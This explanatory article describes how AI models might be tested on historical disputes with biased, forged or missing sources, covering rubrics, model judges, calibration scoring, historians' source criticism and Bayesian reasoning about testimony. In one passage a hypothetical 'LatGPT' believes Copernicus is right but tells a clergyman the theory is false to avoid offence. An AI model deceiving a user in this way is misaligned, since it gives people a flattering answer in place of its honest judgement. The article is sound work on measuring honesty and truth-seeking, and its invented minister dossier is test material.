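# Testing AI models on historical disputes with conflicting and partly dishonest sources

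## What the test asks of a model

Historians often have to work out what happened from sources that contradict one another, some of which come from people who had reason to lie. Researchers can give an AI model the same problem and grade how it handles the evidence. In an invented case, a critic of the government is killed, and the question is whether a minister ordered the killing. The minister denies it. A subordinate on trial for the crime says the minister ordered it, and a newspaper hostile to the minister repeats the charge. The ministry's files might have settled the matter, but someone burned them.

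The test evaluates a language model, a program that developers train on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its training data contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. In a closed-book test, the model answers only from what it learned in training, while in an open-book test it also receives documents. Here the documents are a fixed set, called a dossier, that contains the denial, the trial testimony, the newspaper article and a note on the fire.

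### Recalling, summarising and judging

A model can answer the question about the minister by recalling a verdict, summarising the sources or judging between them, and a carelessly designed test gives credit for all three.

If the killing is famous, the model's training text probably includes many accounts of it, and the model can repeat their verdict, which may be right, without weighing any evidence. Memory can also make scores on existing history tests hard to interpret. *Preserving Historical Truth* (2026) presents HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset for checking whether models drift into revisionist versions of past events. It compares a model's answers with factual reference accounts, and it cautions that the scores indicate closeness to those references and are not definitive evidence of revisionism. A model could score well on such a comparison through either good judgement or memory.

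A summary reports what each source contains. For example, a minister denies that an order was given, while a subordinate and a newspaper both allege that it was. Such a summary can be accurate and still leave the reader unsure what to believe. It can even mislead, because it seems to set two accusations against one denial, when the newspaper only printed what the subordinate told the court.

Judging means stating how probable it is that the minister gave the order, and which documents moved the estimate. A good answer might put the order at somewhat more likely than not, add that the newspaper contributes almost nothing, and name the record that would help most, such as what the subordinate told police before any lawyer suggested a deal. It might also conclude that the dossier contains too little evidence for a verdict. Researchers can test separately whether a model recognises this. In *Do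 LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined search agents, models that look for documents before they answer. The agents were versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The researchers graded, among other things, whether an agent could tell if it had enough evidence to answer, and their framework exposed gaps in behaviour that scoring the final answers alone had missed.

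### Four difficulties in the record

Interested testimony is a statement by someone who gains if others believe it. The minister's denial is the plainest example. An innocent minister would deny the order, but a guilty one almost certainly would too, so the denial is weak evidence of innocence. The subordinate also has an interest, since a court may go easier on someone who followed orders than on someone who acted alone. Taking either statement at face value is a mistake, but discarding both is just as bad, because people with a motive to lie also tell the truth and are often the only witnesses.

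Propaganda is material that a party, state or movement puts out to win people to its side. The editors of the hostile newspaper saw nothing. They picked a charge that suited them and would probably have left out facts that hurt their side. A reader might count the accusation twice, because the article looks like a second accusation but has the same origin as the first. The article would deserve more weight if the newspaper's reporters had found another witness.

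Suppose a signed order turns up ten years later in a dealer's catalogue. It may be a forgery, a document made to pass as the work of another person or period. A genuine order would nearly settle the question, but a forged one would mainly show what somebody wanted others to believe. Because a forger can supply exactly the document that would decide the dispute, the one that looks like the best evidence in the dossier needs the most checking. A model that reads a typed transcript cannot examine ink or paper, so it has to rely on the wording, the dates, the official titles and whatever the dossier records about where the document has been.

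The files burned and nobody can produce a written order, which a defender of the minister might treat as proof that none existed. This is an argument from silence, an inference from the absence of a record that one would expect if the event had happened. It is weak here because the fire would have destroyed any order along with everything else. The fire may itself be evidence. If the minister's staff emptied one cabinet into a stove the night before a search, they probably had something to hide, but if a bomb hit the building, the loss is not evidence about guilt. If the dossier records only that the files burned, a good answer leaves both possibilities open. Historians have long had rules for judging all these kinds of sources, and probability theory offers a way to quantify those judgments.

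### Scoring an answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed method of scoring, which lets researchers compare models. A simple program can mark the answers if each question has a short right answer. An answer about the minister runs to several paragraphs, so graders need a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. The rubric might give two points for noticing that the newspaper depends on the trial, two for explaining why the missing order proves little, and one for naming evidence that would change the verdict.

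Experts take a long time to read hundreds of such answers, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. They have to check each time how well it can replace human graders. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from a project in the Anthropic AI Safety Fellows programme, describes a model judge that uses a debate to assess answers to difficult conceptual questions. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.595 with human ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The researchers then used it to grade models from before mid-2024, and DeepSeek and GPT models did best. They do not know whether the agreement with human ratings would last if developers began training models to get high ratings from the judge. Human experts also disagree about what a good answer is, so agreement with them is only limited evidence that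 a judge grades well.

Confidence has to be measured separately from reasoning, which a rubric can grade. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. If a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 0.7 to each of a hundred claims, about seventy of them should be true. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. A model that gives 0.7 to a true claim scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A model that gives 0.99 to a false claim scores (0.99 − 0)² = 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1.

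| Stated probability | Score if the claim is true | Score if the claim is false | Average score if 70% of such claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.29 |

The last column shows why this measure is useful. When 70% of the claims are true, a model that always states the probability *q* has an average score of 0.7(*q* − 1)² + 0.3*q*², which simplifies to 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)². This is lowest when *q* is 0.7, so the model does best by stating the actual share of true claims. Statisticians call a measure with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. An overconfident model that always answers 0.9 scores the same as one that always answers 0.5, and one that always answers 0.99 scores worse. For comparison, a crowd of human forecasters scored 0.15 on the forecasting questions in *Defining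 AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*.

If half the claims in a test are true, a model that gives every claim a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score is a better measure because it also depends on how well a model separates likely claims from unlikely ones. It has to be averaged over many questions, since a model that gives 0.7 to a false claim gets a penalty of 0.49 even if the evidence supported exactly 0.7. Researchers also need to know which claims are true, so they have to choose disputes that later evidence settled, or invent cases and decide the truth themselves. For other disputes, they have to rely on a rubric and the judgment of the people who wrote it.

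### Honest answers and truth-seeking answers

A model may give a wrong verdict because it is concealing a better one, or because it never reasoned its way to one. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* illustrates the difference with "LatGPT", an imaginary model of the year 1543 whose training text includes much Church writing. Copernicus has just published a book arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun, and a user asks whether he is right. A dishonest LatGPT reasons that he probably is, notes that the user is a clergyman who would be angry to hear it, and replies that the theory is false. An honest LatGPT that does not seek the truth reasons that the theory contradicts the Pope, concludes that it is false, and says so. A truth-seeking LatGPT treats astronomical observations as a more reliable guide than the Pope and replies that the theory might be true, depending on how well it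 predicts future observations.

A dishonest model and an honest one can give the user the same answer, so a test that grades only the verdict cannot distinguish them. Testers can learn more by varying the pressure, for example by asking the question once for a clergyman and once for an astronomer. MASK, a set of more than 1,000 scenarios, addresses the honesty side of the problem. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems* explains that developers often report that their models are becoming more "truthful", a word that conflates honesty with accuracy. A model can improve at one without improving at the other.

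*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, uses a wider sense of honesty that includes calibration. Anthropic wants Claude's uncertainty to follow evidence and sound reasoning even where that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies, and describes honesty as partly a matter of refusing to deceive oneself. By that standard, the LatGPT that defers to the Pope arguably falls short of honesty too. The narrower sense is more useful for historical disputes because it separates insincerity from poor judgment of the evidence. A model trained mostly on newspapers that printed the minister's denial as fact could sincerely repeat the denial and still fail the test.

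Truth-seeking, in the sense of the Copernicus example, is a model's ability to use reasoning to challenge the beliefs it absorbed in training. The post concedes that a model which challenged all of them would be hopeless. Requiring the changes to lead towards the truth doesn't solve this without a way to tell whether they do. The post therefore lists seven failures of truth-seeking and tries to measure each one. Several could easily appear in an answer about the minister: bending the answer to avoid offence, repeating common wisdom, or writing so vaguely that no discovery could prove the answer wrong.

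Confirmation bias, another of the seven, can be measured without an answer key. A reasoner who follows the laws of probability cannot expect further thought to move its estimate in a particular direction on average. If it expected its estimate to rise from 0.6 to 0.7 on average, it should have said 0.7 already. Testers can therefore record a model's probability before and after it reasons about each of many cases, and check whether the first number predicts the direction of the change. If the model regularly ends up surer of whichever verdict it first leaned towards, guilt or innocence, its reasoning is adding confidence that the evidence does not justify.

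### Why people want such a test

Much of the case for such tests comes from work on "AI for epistemics", the use of AI to help people find out what is true. Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, published *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* in 2024. The paper starts from the expectation that AI will eventually take over the work of producing and communicating knowledge. It contrasts building technology with understanding the world. Engineers usually get clear feedback from experiments and can often use precise mathematical models, while people who analyse policy or forecast events have to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias. The question about the minister requires the second kind of work.

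The contrast matters because developers improve what they can check. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* points out that coding agents are so good partly because it is easy to check whether code works. Where no such check exists, training may reward answers that people find persuasive. The article calls the resulting danger "epistemic misalignment", in which powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. A fluent, well-organised but wrong verdict on the minister would be a small example of this.

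Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a public set of "epistemic virtue evals", with regular rankings of the leading models. These would give developers something to train towards and users a reason to choose the better model. One proposed test scores stated probabilities with proper scoring rules. Another penalises hedging that hides a commitment, so a model would lose points for saying only that accounts differ. "Flip tests" swap the organisation or ideology attached to a position and leave the rest of the scenario unchanged. In an invented dossier about a minister, for example, testers could change the minister's party from left-wing to right-wing. If nothing else in the case depends on the party, the model's probability should not change.

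The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gives guidance on a July 2025 executive order about the language models that the US government buys. Those models must prioritize historical accuracy, among other things, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A model could technically comply by attaching the same caveat to every answer. Testing it on dossiers with varying strengths of evidence would show whether it expresses more uncertainty when the evidence is weaker.

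Forecasting is the main alternative to historical disputes as a source of such tests, since events eventually reveal who was right. But testers have to wait for those events, and few forecasting questions depend on a forged letter or a burned archive. The answer to a historical dispute may already be known because an archive has opened or a participant has confessed. The drawback is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Forethought suggests partly avoiding this by questioning models about events after their training cutoff, and regards using models trained only on much older text as a more ambitious approach.

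There is also some evidence that a model's result on one test may not carry over to other tasks. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* compared different sets of instructions, averaging results over about ten unnamed models. Instructions that made the models more accurate at forecasting were no more likely than others to make them accurate at reviewing academic papers. When the researchers trained a model on one measure of truth-seeking and tested it on something else, the training failed to help, or did harm, in about half of the cases. If skill at historical judgement transfers as poorly, a model could handle the minister's dossier well and still judge a disputed medical trial badly.

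## How historians judge interested witnesses, propaganda and gaps

Source criticism is historians' practice of asking who made a source, when, from what knowledge and for what purpose, before using it as evidence. People doubted documents long before there were rules for it. In *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*, the French historian Marc Bloch quotes an eleventh-century squire from Lorraine who was fighting a lawsuit against monks. The monks had a stack of charters, and the squire protested that anyone can write anything with ink.

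Bloch dates the real advance to 1681, when the Benedictine monk Jean Mabillon published rules for telling forged charters from genuine ones. Mabillon was replying to Daniel Papebroeck, a Jesuit scholar who had concluded that all the charters monasteries held from the Merovingian kings, the early rulers of the Franks, were false. Mabillon answered that some were forged and some were genuine. In the nineteenth century German historians made such checking a professional duty. Leopold von Ranke devoted a volume of his first work (1824) to criticizing earlier historians, and argued that Francesco Guicciardini, whom scholars had trusted as a witness to Italy's wars, took much of his material from other books. Students then learned the method from manuals, chiefly Ernst Bernheim's (1889) and Langlois and Seignobos's *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898).

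The manuals divide source criticism into external and internal criticism. In external criticism, historians check whether a document is genuine by working out when, where and by whom it was made, what earlier material it draws on, and whether the text has changed since. In internal criticism, they judge what its contents are worth as evidence.

### Is the document genuine?

The standard example of external criticism is the Donation of Constantine, supposedly a legal grant by the Roman emperor Constantine, who died in 337. In it, Constantine recalls how Pope Sylvester cured him of leprosy, and he gives the popes Rome, Italy and the western provinces for ever. At least ten popes cited it, and almost everyone accepted it from the ninth century to the fifteenth.

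In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that the Donation of Constantine was a forgery. He did so partly by studying how the meaning and use of words change over time, a method historians still rely on. Christopher Coleman, who translated Valla's *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* (1922), credits him with the first effective use of this method. The Donation lists "satraps" among the officials of Rome, although satraps were Persian governors. Later scholars used the same method to find out where the forgery came from. The forgery's vocabulary matches papal documents of the 750s and 760s, and one passage closely resembles a letter that Pope Paul I sent in 757.

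Valla's test uses only a document's wording, so a model reading a typed dossier could in principle apply it. But it catches careless forgers more easily than learned ones, and passing it shows only that a document is genuine. Langlois and Seignobos complain that readers treat "authentic" documents as "sincere", as if a real signature guaranteed a true statement.

Common sense is a poor substitute for these checks. Bloch cites a grant in which the tenth-century emperor Otto I conceded territory to the popes. Nobody could have carried out the concessions, which contradicted Otto's earlier acts and had no effect on later ones. The grant is certainly genuine, though a sensible modern reader would call it a forgery. Bloch's explanation is that people in Otto's time tolerated a surprising gap between what they wrote and what they did.

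### What did the author know and want?

In internal criticism, historians judge each statement separately, because one document can mix lies, honest mistakes and accurate reports. Even a bill of sale contains separate claims about the date, the place, the seller, the buyer, the object and the price. For each statement, Langlois and Seignobos ask whether the author had a reason to lie and whether the author was in a position to know.

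Authors lie for personal gain, but also out of loyalty to a group, from vanity, to avoid shocking the public, or to improve a story. Officials lie because a form requires them to certify that everything went according to the rules. The historian has to work out what the author *thought* they would gain, which may differ from what a modern reader would want in the same position. It also helps to know which group the author cared about most, since everyone belongs to several.

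To judge an author's knowledge, historians ask where the author stood, how much attention they were paying and, above all, how soon they wrote the account. Answers given under questioning need particular care, because every question suggests an answer or at least the form of one. In the invented case of the murdered critic, a historian would want to know whether the subordinate volunteered the minister's name or an interrogator mentioned it first.

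Tone and detail are weak evidence of whether a source is truthful. A practised liar can sound more convinced than an honest person who is unsure, and precise details may come only from the author's imagination. This matters for testing language models, which work only from text and could easily give a vivid account too much weight.

When two statements really contradict each other, Langlois and Seignobos forbid a compromise between them. If one witness says that two and two make four and another says five, the historian should not conclude four and a half. The historian has to find out which statement is more suspect, and should draw no conclusion if both are. Even a statement that holds up under every question is only probable. "Criticism can prove no fact; it only yields probabilities," they write. This suggests assigning numerical probabilities to statements, though they never tried to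 do so.

### Five working rules and their failures

Historians prefer records made at the time by someone who was present. Langlois and Seignobos treat memoirs as second-hand documents, because an author writing years later reports a recollection that may have merged with others. But records made at the time can be false too. Reporters use the programme to write up meetings they never attended, and official minutes often get the names of those present wrong. Being present also helps less than one might expect, since a general describing his own battle mostly repeats what his officers told him.

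Historians find it harder to establish that sources are independent than that they were near the event. Two sources are independent if neither copied the other and they do not share an origin, so a hundred copies of one observation count as only one piece of evidence. Two accounts that give the same details in the same order probably have a common origin, because separate observers of the same event notice different things. Langlois and Seignobos therefore argue that a few points of agreement between otherwise different accounts prove more than a near-perfect match.

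Witnesses who did not copy from each other may still share a motive. On 19 April 1775 British troops and local militiamen clashed at Lexington, Massachusetts, in the first fighting of the American Revolutionary War. Afterwards 34 of the militiamen signed a single deposition. It does not amount to 34 independent accounts, because the men all signed the same text and all had reason to blame the British.

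A lack of contradiction can also mislead. Readers accept the wars of the Medes, an ancient Iranian people, on the word of Herodotus alone, but argue over the French Revolution, which hundreds of contemporaries described. Langlois and Seignobos call this discreditable. People feel surest when they are least able to check, and a model might do the same with a dossier that contains a single confident source.

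An author's purpose shows which statements need checking, but it doesn't prove them false. Valla, for example, was secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, Sicily and Naples, who was pressing territorial claims against the pope, and Coleman thinks the treatise may well have been part of that campaign. Valla therefore had a strong motive to argue that the Donation was a forgery, but his conclusion was correct. Propaganda can also be reliable on matters its author had no reason to distort. The American historian Louis Gottschalk gave the example of an advertisement that offers a brand of coffee at every reliable grocer's for an unusual price. A reader can doubt everything in it except that the brand exists.

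Blanket distrust is no safer than blanket trust. During the First World War, Bloch knew a veterinary surgeon who refused to believe anything in the newspapers but accepted the wildest rumours from anyone he happened to meet.

A statement against the speaker's own interest usually deserves extra weight. In an essay for the American Historical Association (1992), the psychologist Sam Wineburg mentions a British officer at Lexington who admits in his diary that he lost control of his troops. The officer had no obvious reason to invent that. But what looks like an admission may be a boast. Charles IX of France declared himself responsible for the Massacre of St Bartholomew, the killing of French Protestants in 1572. Langlois and Seignobos regard his claim as false, and they would apply the rule only where the historian knows what effect the speaker wanted and on whom. The invented case needs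 the same caution, because the subordinate harms himself by confessing to the killing but may shorten his sentence by naming the minister. His confession therefore lends little support to the accusation.

Historians can still use a lie they have exposed as evidence about the liar. The Donation is worthless as evidence of what Constantine gave away, but historians can learn a good deal from it about Rome in the mid-eighth century, when the popes were breaking with the emperor in Constantinople and taking over political control in Italy. Coleman infers that the forger wanted a legal warrant for a change already under way.

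This rule fails when convention required the falsehood. Scholars once thought certain medieval churchmen were humble because, on the day of their election, they refused the office and said they were unworthy of it. Comparing these elections with others showed that new office-holders routinely refused in this way, so historians can learn nothing about the man from the words. Individual lies can also mislead. If the minister gave a false account of where he was that night, he may have been hiding a love affair.

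### When silence counts as evidence

Langlois and Seignobos accept an argument from silence only if every document that might have mentioned the event has survived and the event was one that people could not fail to notice and write down. Silence in a document that would naturally mention the event is much stronger evidence that it did not happen than a lack of documents is.

They accept the argument from silence in two situations. In one, an author set out to record every fact of a certain kind and knew them all. The *Notitia Dignitatum*, a late Roman register of offices, named every province of the empire, so a province missing from it did not exist at the time. In the other, the author would inevitably have thought of the fact. Gregory of Tours, a sixth-century bishop, could hardly have described the lives of the Frankish kings without mentioning regular assemblies of the people if there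 had been any.

Both situations depend on a judgement about what the author knew. Langlois and Seignobos also cite the Roman historian Tacitus, who tried to list the peoples of Germany, and they treat a people's absence from the list as proof that it did not exist. That conclusion holds only if Tacitus had heard of every people there. Langlois and Seignobos warn against this kind of inference themselves, mocking historians who find no complaints from peasants in the archives and conclude that the peasants had nothing to complain about.

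The missing order would be good evidence of the minister's innocence only if the ministry kept a register of orders, clerks entered secret ones in it, and the register survived. Any such register was lost in the fire, and it is doubtful that clerks entered secret orders anyway, because governments often avoid putting such decisions on paper. Historians have found no written order from Hitler for the murder of Europe's Jews, but they do not conclude that he never authorised it.

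Gaps in archives have many causes, and the cause affects what a gap means. Much loss is accidental. Historians know Roman Egypt far better than Roman Gaul because dry sand preserved Egyptian papers while the climate of Gaul rotted its records. The abbey of Saint-Benoît-sur-Loire suffered four fires and then a looting, and Bloch points out that nobody could have predicted which kinds of document would survive. Such losses reduce the evidence without obviously favouring either side of a dispute.

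Some records are lost deliberately. Bloch blames missing records on negligence and on the passion for secrecy, which he considers more dangerous. Ministers burn their private notes if they have time, so historians get to read them when a revolution drives the ministers out too quickly. Similarly, prosperous companies eventually pulp their papers, while those of bankrupt companies survive in court archives. Governments and companies that collapsed may therefore leave fuller records of their misdeeds than those that lasted, and a historian comparing the two could wrongly conclude that the collapsed ones behaved worse.

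In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued that silences arise at four moments: when people create sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to tell a story, and when they decide in retrospect which stories matter. His main case was the Haitian Revolution, which Western historians long neglected even though it had left plenty of records. History books can therefore omit a fact that is in the archive. Whoever compiles a dossier for a test also makes such choices, so a fair dossier would include a note on what the compiler searched and left out.

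### Wineburg's comparison of historians and students

Most of these rules come from manuals, which describe what historians ought to do. To study what they actually did, Wineburg asked eight historians and eight high-school seniors to think aloud while they read about Lexington (*Historical Problem Solving*, 1991). He deliberately chose a question with no right answer. The participants saw eight conflicting written documents and three pictures of the fighting, then chose the most accurate picture and ranked the documents by trustworthiness. *Historical Thinking* (Cowgill and Waring, 2017), which reused these materials, reports that they included the militiamen's deposition, a London newspaper story, a British soldier's narrative, a passage from a 1963 school textbook and an extract from a 1961 novel.

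| Measure | Eight historians | Eight students |
|---|---|---|
| How often they looked at a document's source before reading it | 98% | 31% |
| Average correlation between two people's trust rankings | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Number who ranked the British officer's diary first or second | 8 | 0 |
| Placing of the school textbook | Last, below the novel | At or near the top for three students |

Factual knowledge does not explain the gap between the historians and the students. The students were strong and had studied history for four years, while only four of the historians specialised in the United States. The other four averaged 35% on a quiz from an American textbook. In a companion paper, *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (1991), Wineburg reports that two students identified more names and events than one of the historians did.

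That paper also describes how a medievalist who got only a third of the quiz right read a letter by the colonial leader Joseph Warren. Warren had sent it to London nine days after the fighting, along with eyewitness statements. The medievalist saw at once that the letter professed loyalty to the king while blaming his government, and that Warren hoped to win over readers in England. This suggests that judgement can work on unfamiliar material, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to test it separately from memory.

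*Understanding Historical Thinking at Historic Sites* (Baron, 2012) defines the three habits that Wineburg identified in the historians' reading. Sourcing is looking at where a document comes from before reading it. Corroboration is comparing documents with one another, and contextualisation is placing a document in its time and place.

One historian read a claim that the colonists were drawn up in "regular order" and remembered that an earlier document had described their formation. He leafed back, saw that the description came from the novel, burst out laughing, and discarded it. A student who had at first distrusted the same extract later forgot where its details came from and included them in his account of the battle. Models that read long dossiers could also lose track of which source a detail came from.

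Knowing the outcome could lead students to misjudge a source. One of the best-informed students dismissed Warren's declarations of loyalty as hypocrisy because he knew that the colonies declared independence a year later. Warren was an interested author, but his declarations may have been sincere.

The study had only sixteen participants and measured their agreement rather than their accuracy. The correlation of 0.65 shows that the historians read the sources in similar ways, but it does not establish that the officer's diary was the best guide to what happened. The manuals' rule about admissions is a good reason to think it was.

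### Do historians agree on a method?

Grading a model against "the historical method" assumes that such a method exists, which the American historian David Hackett Fischer denied in *Historians' Fallacies* (1970). He wrote that historians are likely to agree in principle, but that specific canons of proof are "neither widely observed nor generally agreed upon".

Wineburg's rankings are some evidence of a shared approach, since his historians worked on subjects as far apart as Japan and British prisons. However, they had all trained at one of four American universities. The manuals disagree on important points. Langlois and Seignobos reject legends outright and see no good reason to rely on oral tradition to establish a particular fact. Gilbert Garraghan's 1946 guide accepts oral traditions under certain conditions, for example that they concern an important public event and that people with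 an interest in denying it did not protest.

Scholars also disagree on how much evidence is enough. Langlois and Seignobos say a historian should not assert a fact on the word of one witness, however honest, though they admit that historians do this all the time. In 1984 the philosopher C. Behan McCullagh proposed instead that a historian may accept a hypothesis if it explains more of the evidence than its rivals, makes that evidence more probable and needs fewer new assumptions. By that standard, one witness might be enough if the surrounding facts fitted well.

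Even summaries of the manuals can't be trusted as an answer key. A widely used textbook by Martha Howell and Walter Prevenier, *From Reliable Sources* (2001), attributes a seven-step procedure to Bernheim and to Langlois and Seignobos. The first step treats an event as proved if all the sources agree, but Langlois and Seignobos tell readers to resist that conclusion until they have shown that the sources are independent. The last step relies on common sense when sources conflict and nothing else can decide between them, which is risky in light of Otto's grant. A grader who followed the seven steps could mark down an answer that follows Langlois and Seignobos's actual advice.

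Fischer's objection makes it unfair to penalise a model for requiring a second witness before it reaches a verdict, or for doing without one, as long as it explains why. A grader can still fairly penalise a model for counting a copy as a second witness or ignoring what an author stood to gain, because none of these writers would defend either error.

### What a grader can look for

A reader can see in a written answer whether a model has applied several of the rules, so historians who write rubrics can award points for them. But a model can learn the vocabulary of source criticism without using it to weigh evidence.

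| Rule | Worth credit | Not worth credit |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness | Stating when the author wrote and whether the author saw the event | Calling a source "primary" |
| Independence | Tracing documents to their origins and counting each origin once | Counting the documents that agree |
| Purpose | Naming what the author stood to gain and which statements this affects | Calling a source "biased" |
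| Admissions | Explaining why the statement really did harm its author | Believing every confession |
| Exposed lies | Asking what the lie was for, including innocent reasons | Treating the lie as proof of guilt |
| Silence | Asking whether anyone would have made a record and whether it would have survived | Noting that no record exists |

There is evidence that people learn the vocabulary first. When researchers repeated Wineburg's task with ten students from a school that taught historical thinking in all its history courses, the students used all three habits more often than those in 1991. But they tended to sort sources into reliable and unreliable, and to compare documents in pairs without asking how the whole set fitted together. Students can also give correct answers despite this weakness. Reisman, in *The Difficulty of Assessing Disciplinary Historical Reading*, cites research on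 a New York State history exam in which the reasoning behind students' correct answers had little to do with the historical analysis the exam was supposed to measure.

Graders can at least recognise the habits consistently. Cowgill and Waring sorted the remarks of seven teachers and six students into sourcing, corroboration, contextualisation and close reading, then compared their labels with those of a trained outsider. Agreement was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score measures agreement on which habit a remark shows, and judging how good the remark is is harder.

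Contextualisation is probably the hardest to grade, because the grader needs to know the period. In one of the Lexington documents, a diary entry, Ezra Stiles, the president of Yale College, called the colonists "peasants". Two historians, one from the study's pilot phase, read this as the snobbery of an educated elite. Wineburg checked the *Oxford English Dictionary* and found that in Stiles's day the word could be an insult or could mean people who worked the land. A grader who used the two historians' reading as the answer key would have marked down a model for leaving the question open, even though that was the better answer.

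## Probability when witnesses have motives and records are missing

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, offers a way to combine the probabilities that source criticism yields. It is a theorem about how far a new piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim, and it is simplest with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3, and an even chance means odds of 1. The rule is:

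new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more probable, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged. Odds are converted back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds. A historian who asks what an author stood to gain is in effect estimating the ratio's denominator, the probability that the author would have made the statement even if it were false.

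### The minister's case in numbers

Suppose the odds that the minister ordered the killing start out even. The figures that follow are as invented as the case.

A guilty minister would deny the order with probability 0.90, and an innocent one with probability 0.98. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.98 = 0.92, so a denial lowers the probability of guilt only from 0.50 to 0.48.

The next piece of evidence is that the order is missing. If the minister is guilty, there is a 0.5 chance that someone wrote the order down and a 0.2 chance that the file survived the fire, so searchers would find it with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and find nothing with probability 0.9. If the minister is innocent, searchers are certain to find nothing. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 / 1 = 0.90, which lowers the probability of guilt to 0.45.

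The subordinate would accuse a guilty minister with probability 0.8 and an innocent one with probability 0.4, because the accusation may shorten the subordinate's sentence either way. That gives a likelihood ratio of 2 and a probability of guilt of 0.62. A witness with nothing to gain might accuse an innocent minister with probability 0.05. Even if fear kept that witness silent half the time when the minister was guilty, the ratio would be 10 and the probability of guilt 0.89. The subordinate's motive makes the testimony much weaker, but the testimony still raises the probability of guilt.

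Finally, two hostile newspapers print the subordinate's accusation. Their editors would have printed it whether or not it was true, so once a reader knows about the testimony, the articles have a likelihood ratio of 1. A reader who mistakes them for two new witnesses doubles the odds twice more and gets a probability of 0.87.

The calculation changes if the archive is intact and the ministry kept careful records. If the minister was guilty, and there was a 0.9 chance that someone wrote the order down and a 0.9 chance that the file survived, searchers would find the order with probability 0.81. Finding nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.19 for guilt over innocence.

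| Evidence, in order | Ratio, burned archive | Probability of guilt | Ratio, intact archive | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| Minister's denial | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| No order found | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Subordinate's accusation | 2 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.26 |
| Two newspapers, treated as copies | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.26 |
| The same newspapers, wrongly treated as independent | 4 | 0.87 | 4 | 0.58 |

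When the archive is intact, the mistake about the newspapers makes a probably innocent minister look probably guilty. But an intact archive isn't enough to clear the minister. If the ministry put only half of such orders on paper, the final probability of guilt would be 0.50, even if each file had a 0.9 chance of surviving.

### What silence and agreement are worth

Archaeologists rely on silence more than historians do, and Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, explains why with a similar calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a site contains remains from a period if people lived there then, *q* the chance that it contains stray remains even if nobody did, and *α* the chance that excavators find remains that are there. The likelihood ratio in favour of an empty site, when the excavators find nothing, is:

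(1 − *αq*) / (1 − *αp*)

People leave so much rubbish that *p* is close to 1 for a settlement. If *α* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.1, the ratio is about 5, which is substantial evidence. For fossil hunters, who might have an *α* of only 0.1, the ratio is about 1.1. These figures are almost the same as those for the minister's archive, where the missing order favours innocence by 5.3 to 1 if the archive is intact and by 1.1 to 1 if it burned.

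In the 1930s the archaeologist Judith Marquet-Krause dug at Et-Tell, which most scholars identified as the biblical town of Ai, and found almost nothing from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. This absence convinced many of them that Joshua's conquest of the town never happened. Written history seldom offers such good conditions for an argument from silence. Wallach cites the philosopher Timothy McGrew, who found that there is no upper limit to the strength of such an argument, but that it is usually weak because surviving texts omit events for many reasons.

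Forgeries resemble the stray remains in Wallach's formula. Suppose a signed order would turn up with probability 0.12 if the minister were guilty and 0.02 if innocent, since forgers might produce one in either case. Finding one would then give a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of guilt, which is strong evidence but far from proof.

Lacking a piece of evidence need not lower a theory's probability by as much as having it would raise it. The ancient historian Richard Carrier (2012), who advocates this arithmetic, claims in *Bayes' Theorem and the Modern Historian* that the two changes are exactly equal. In the burned archive example, starting from even odds, finding nothing lowers the probability of guilt by only 0.026, while finding a certainly genuine order would raise it by 0.50. The changes are equal only when each is multiplied by its chance of happening, since a 95% chance of the small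 fall and a 5% chance of the large rise both come to 0.025.

Agreement between witnesses is the strongest evidence when they agree on something they could hardly have guessed. In *From Unreliable Sources*, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker imagines two people who can't remember a seven-digit number and guess. If they have never communicated, the chance that their guesses match by coincidence is one in ten million. A match therefore shows that something connects their answers, even though neither person is reliable, but the connection might only be that both know the same famous taxi number. On a yes-or-no question, two guessers would agree half the time. This is why an odd story from several independent witnesses can be more convincing than a plausible one, as Bovens and Hartmann (2003) point out in *Testimony*.

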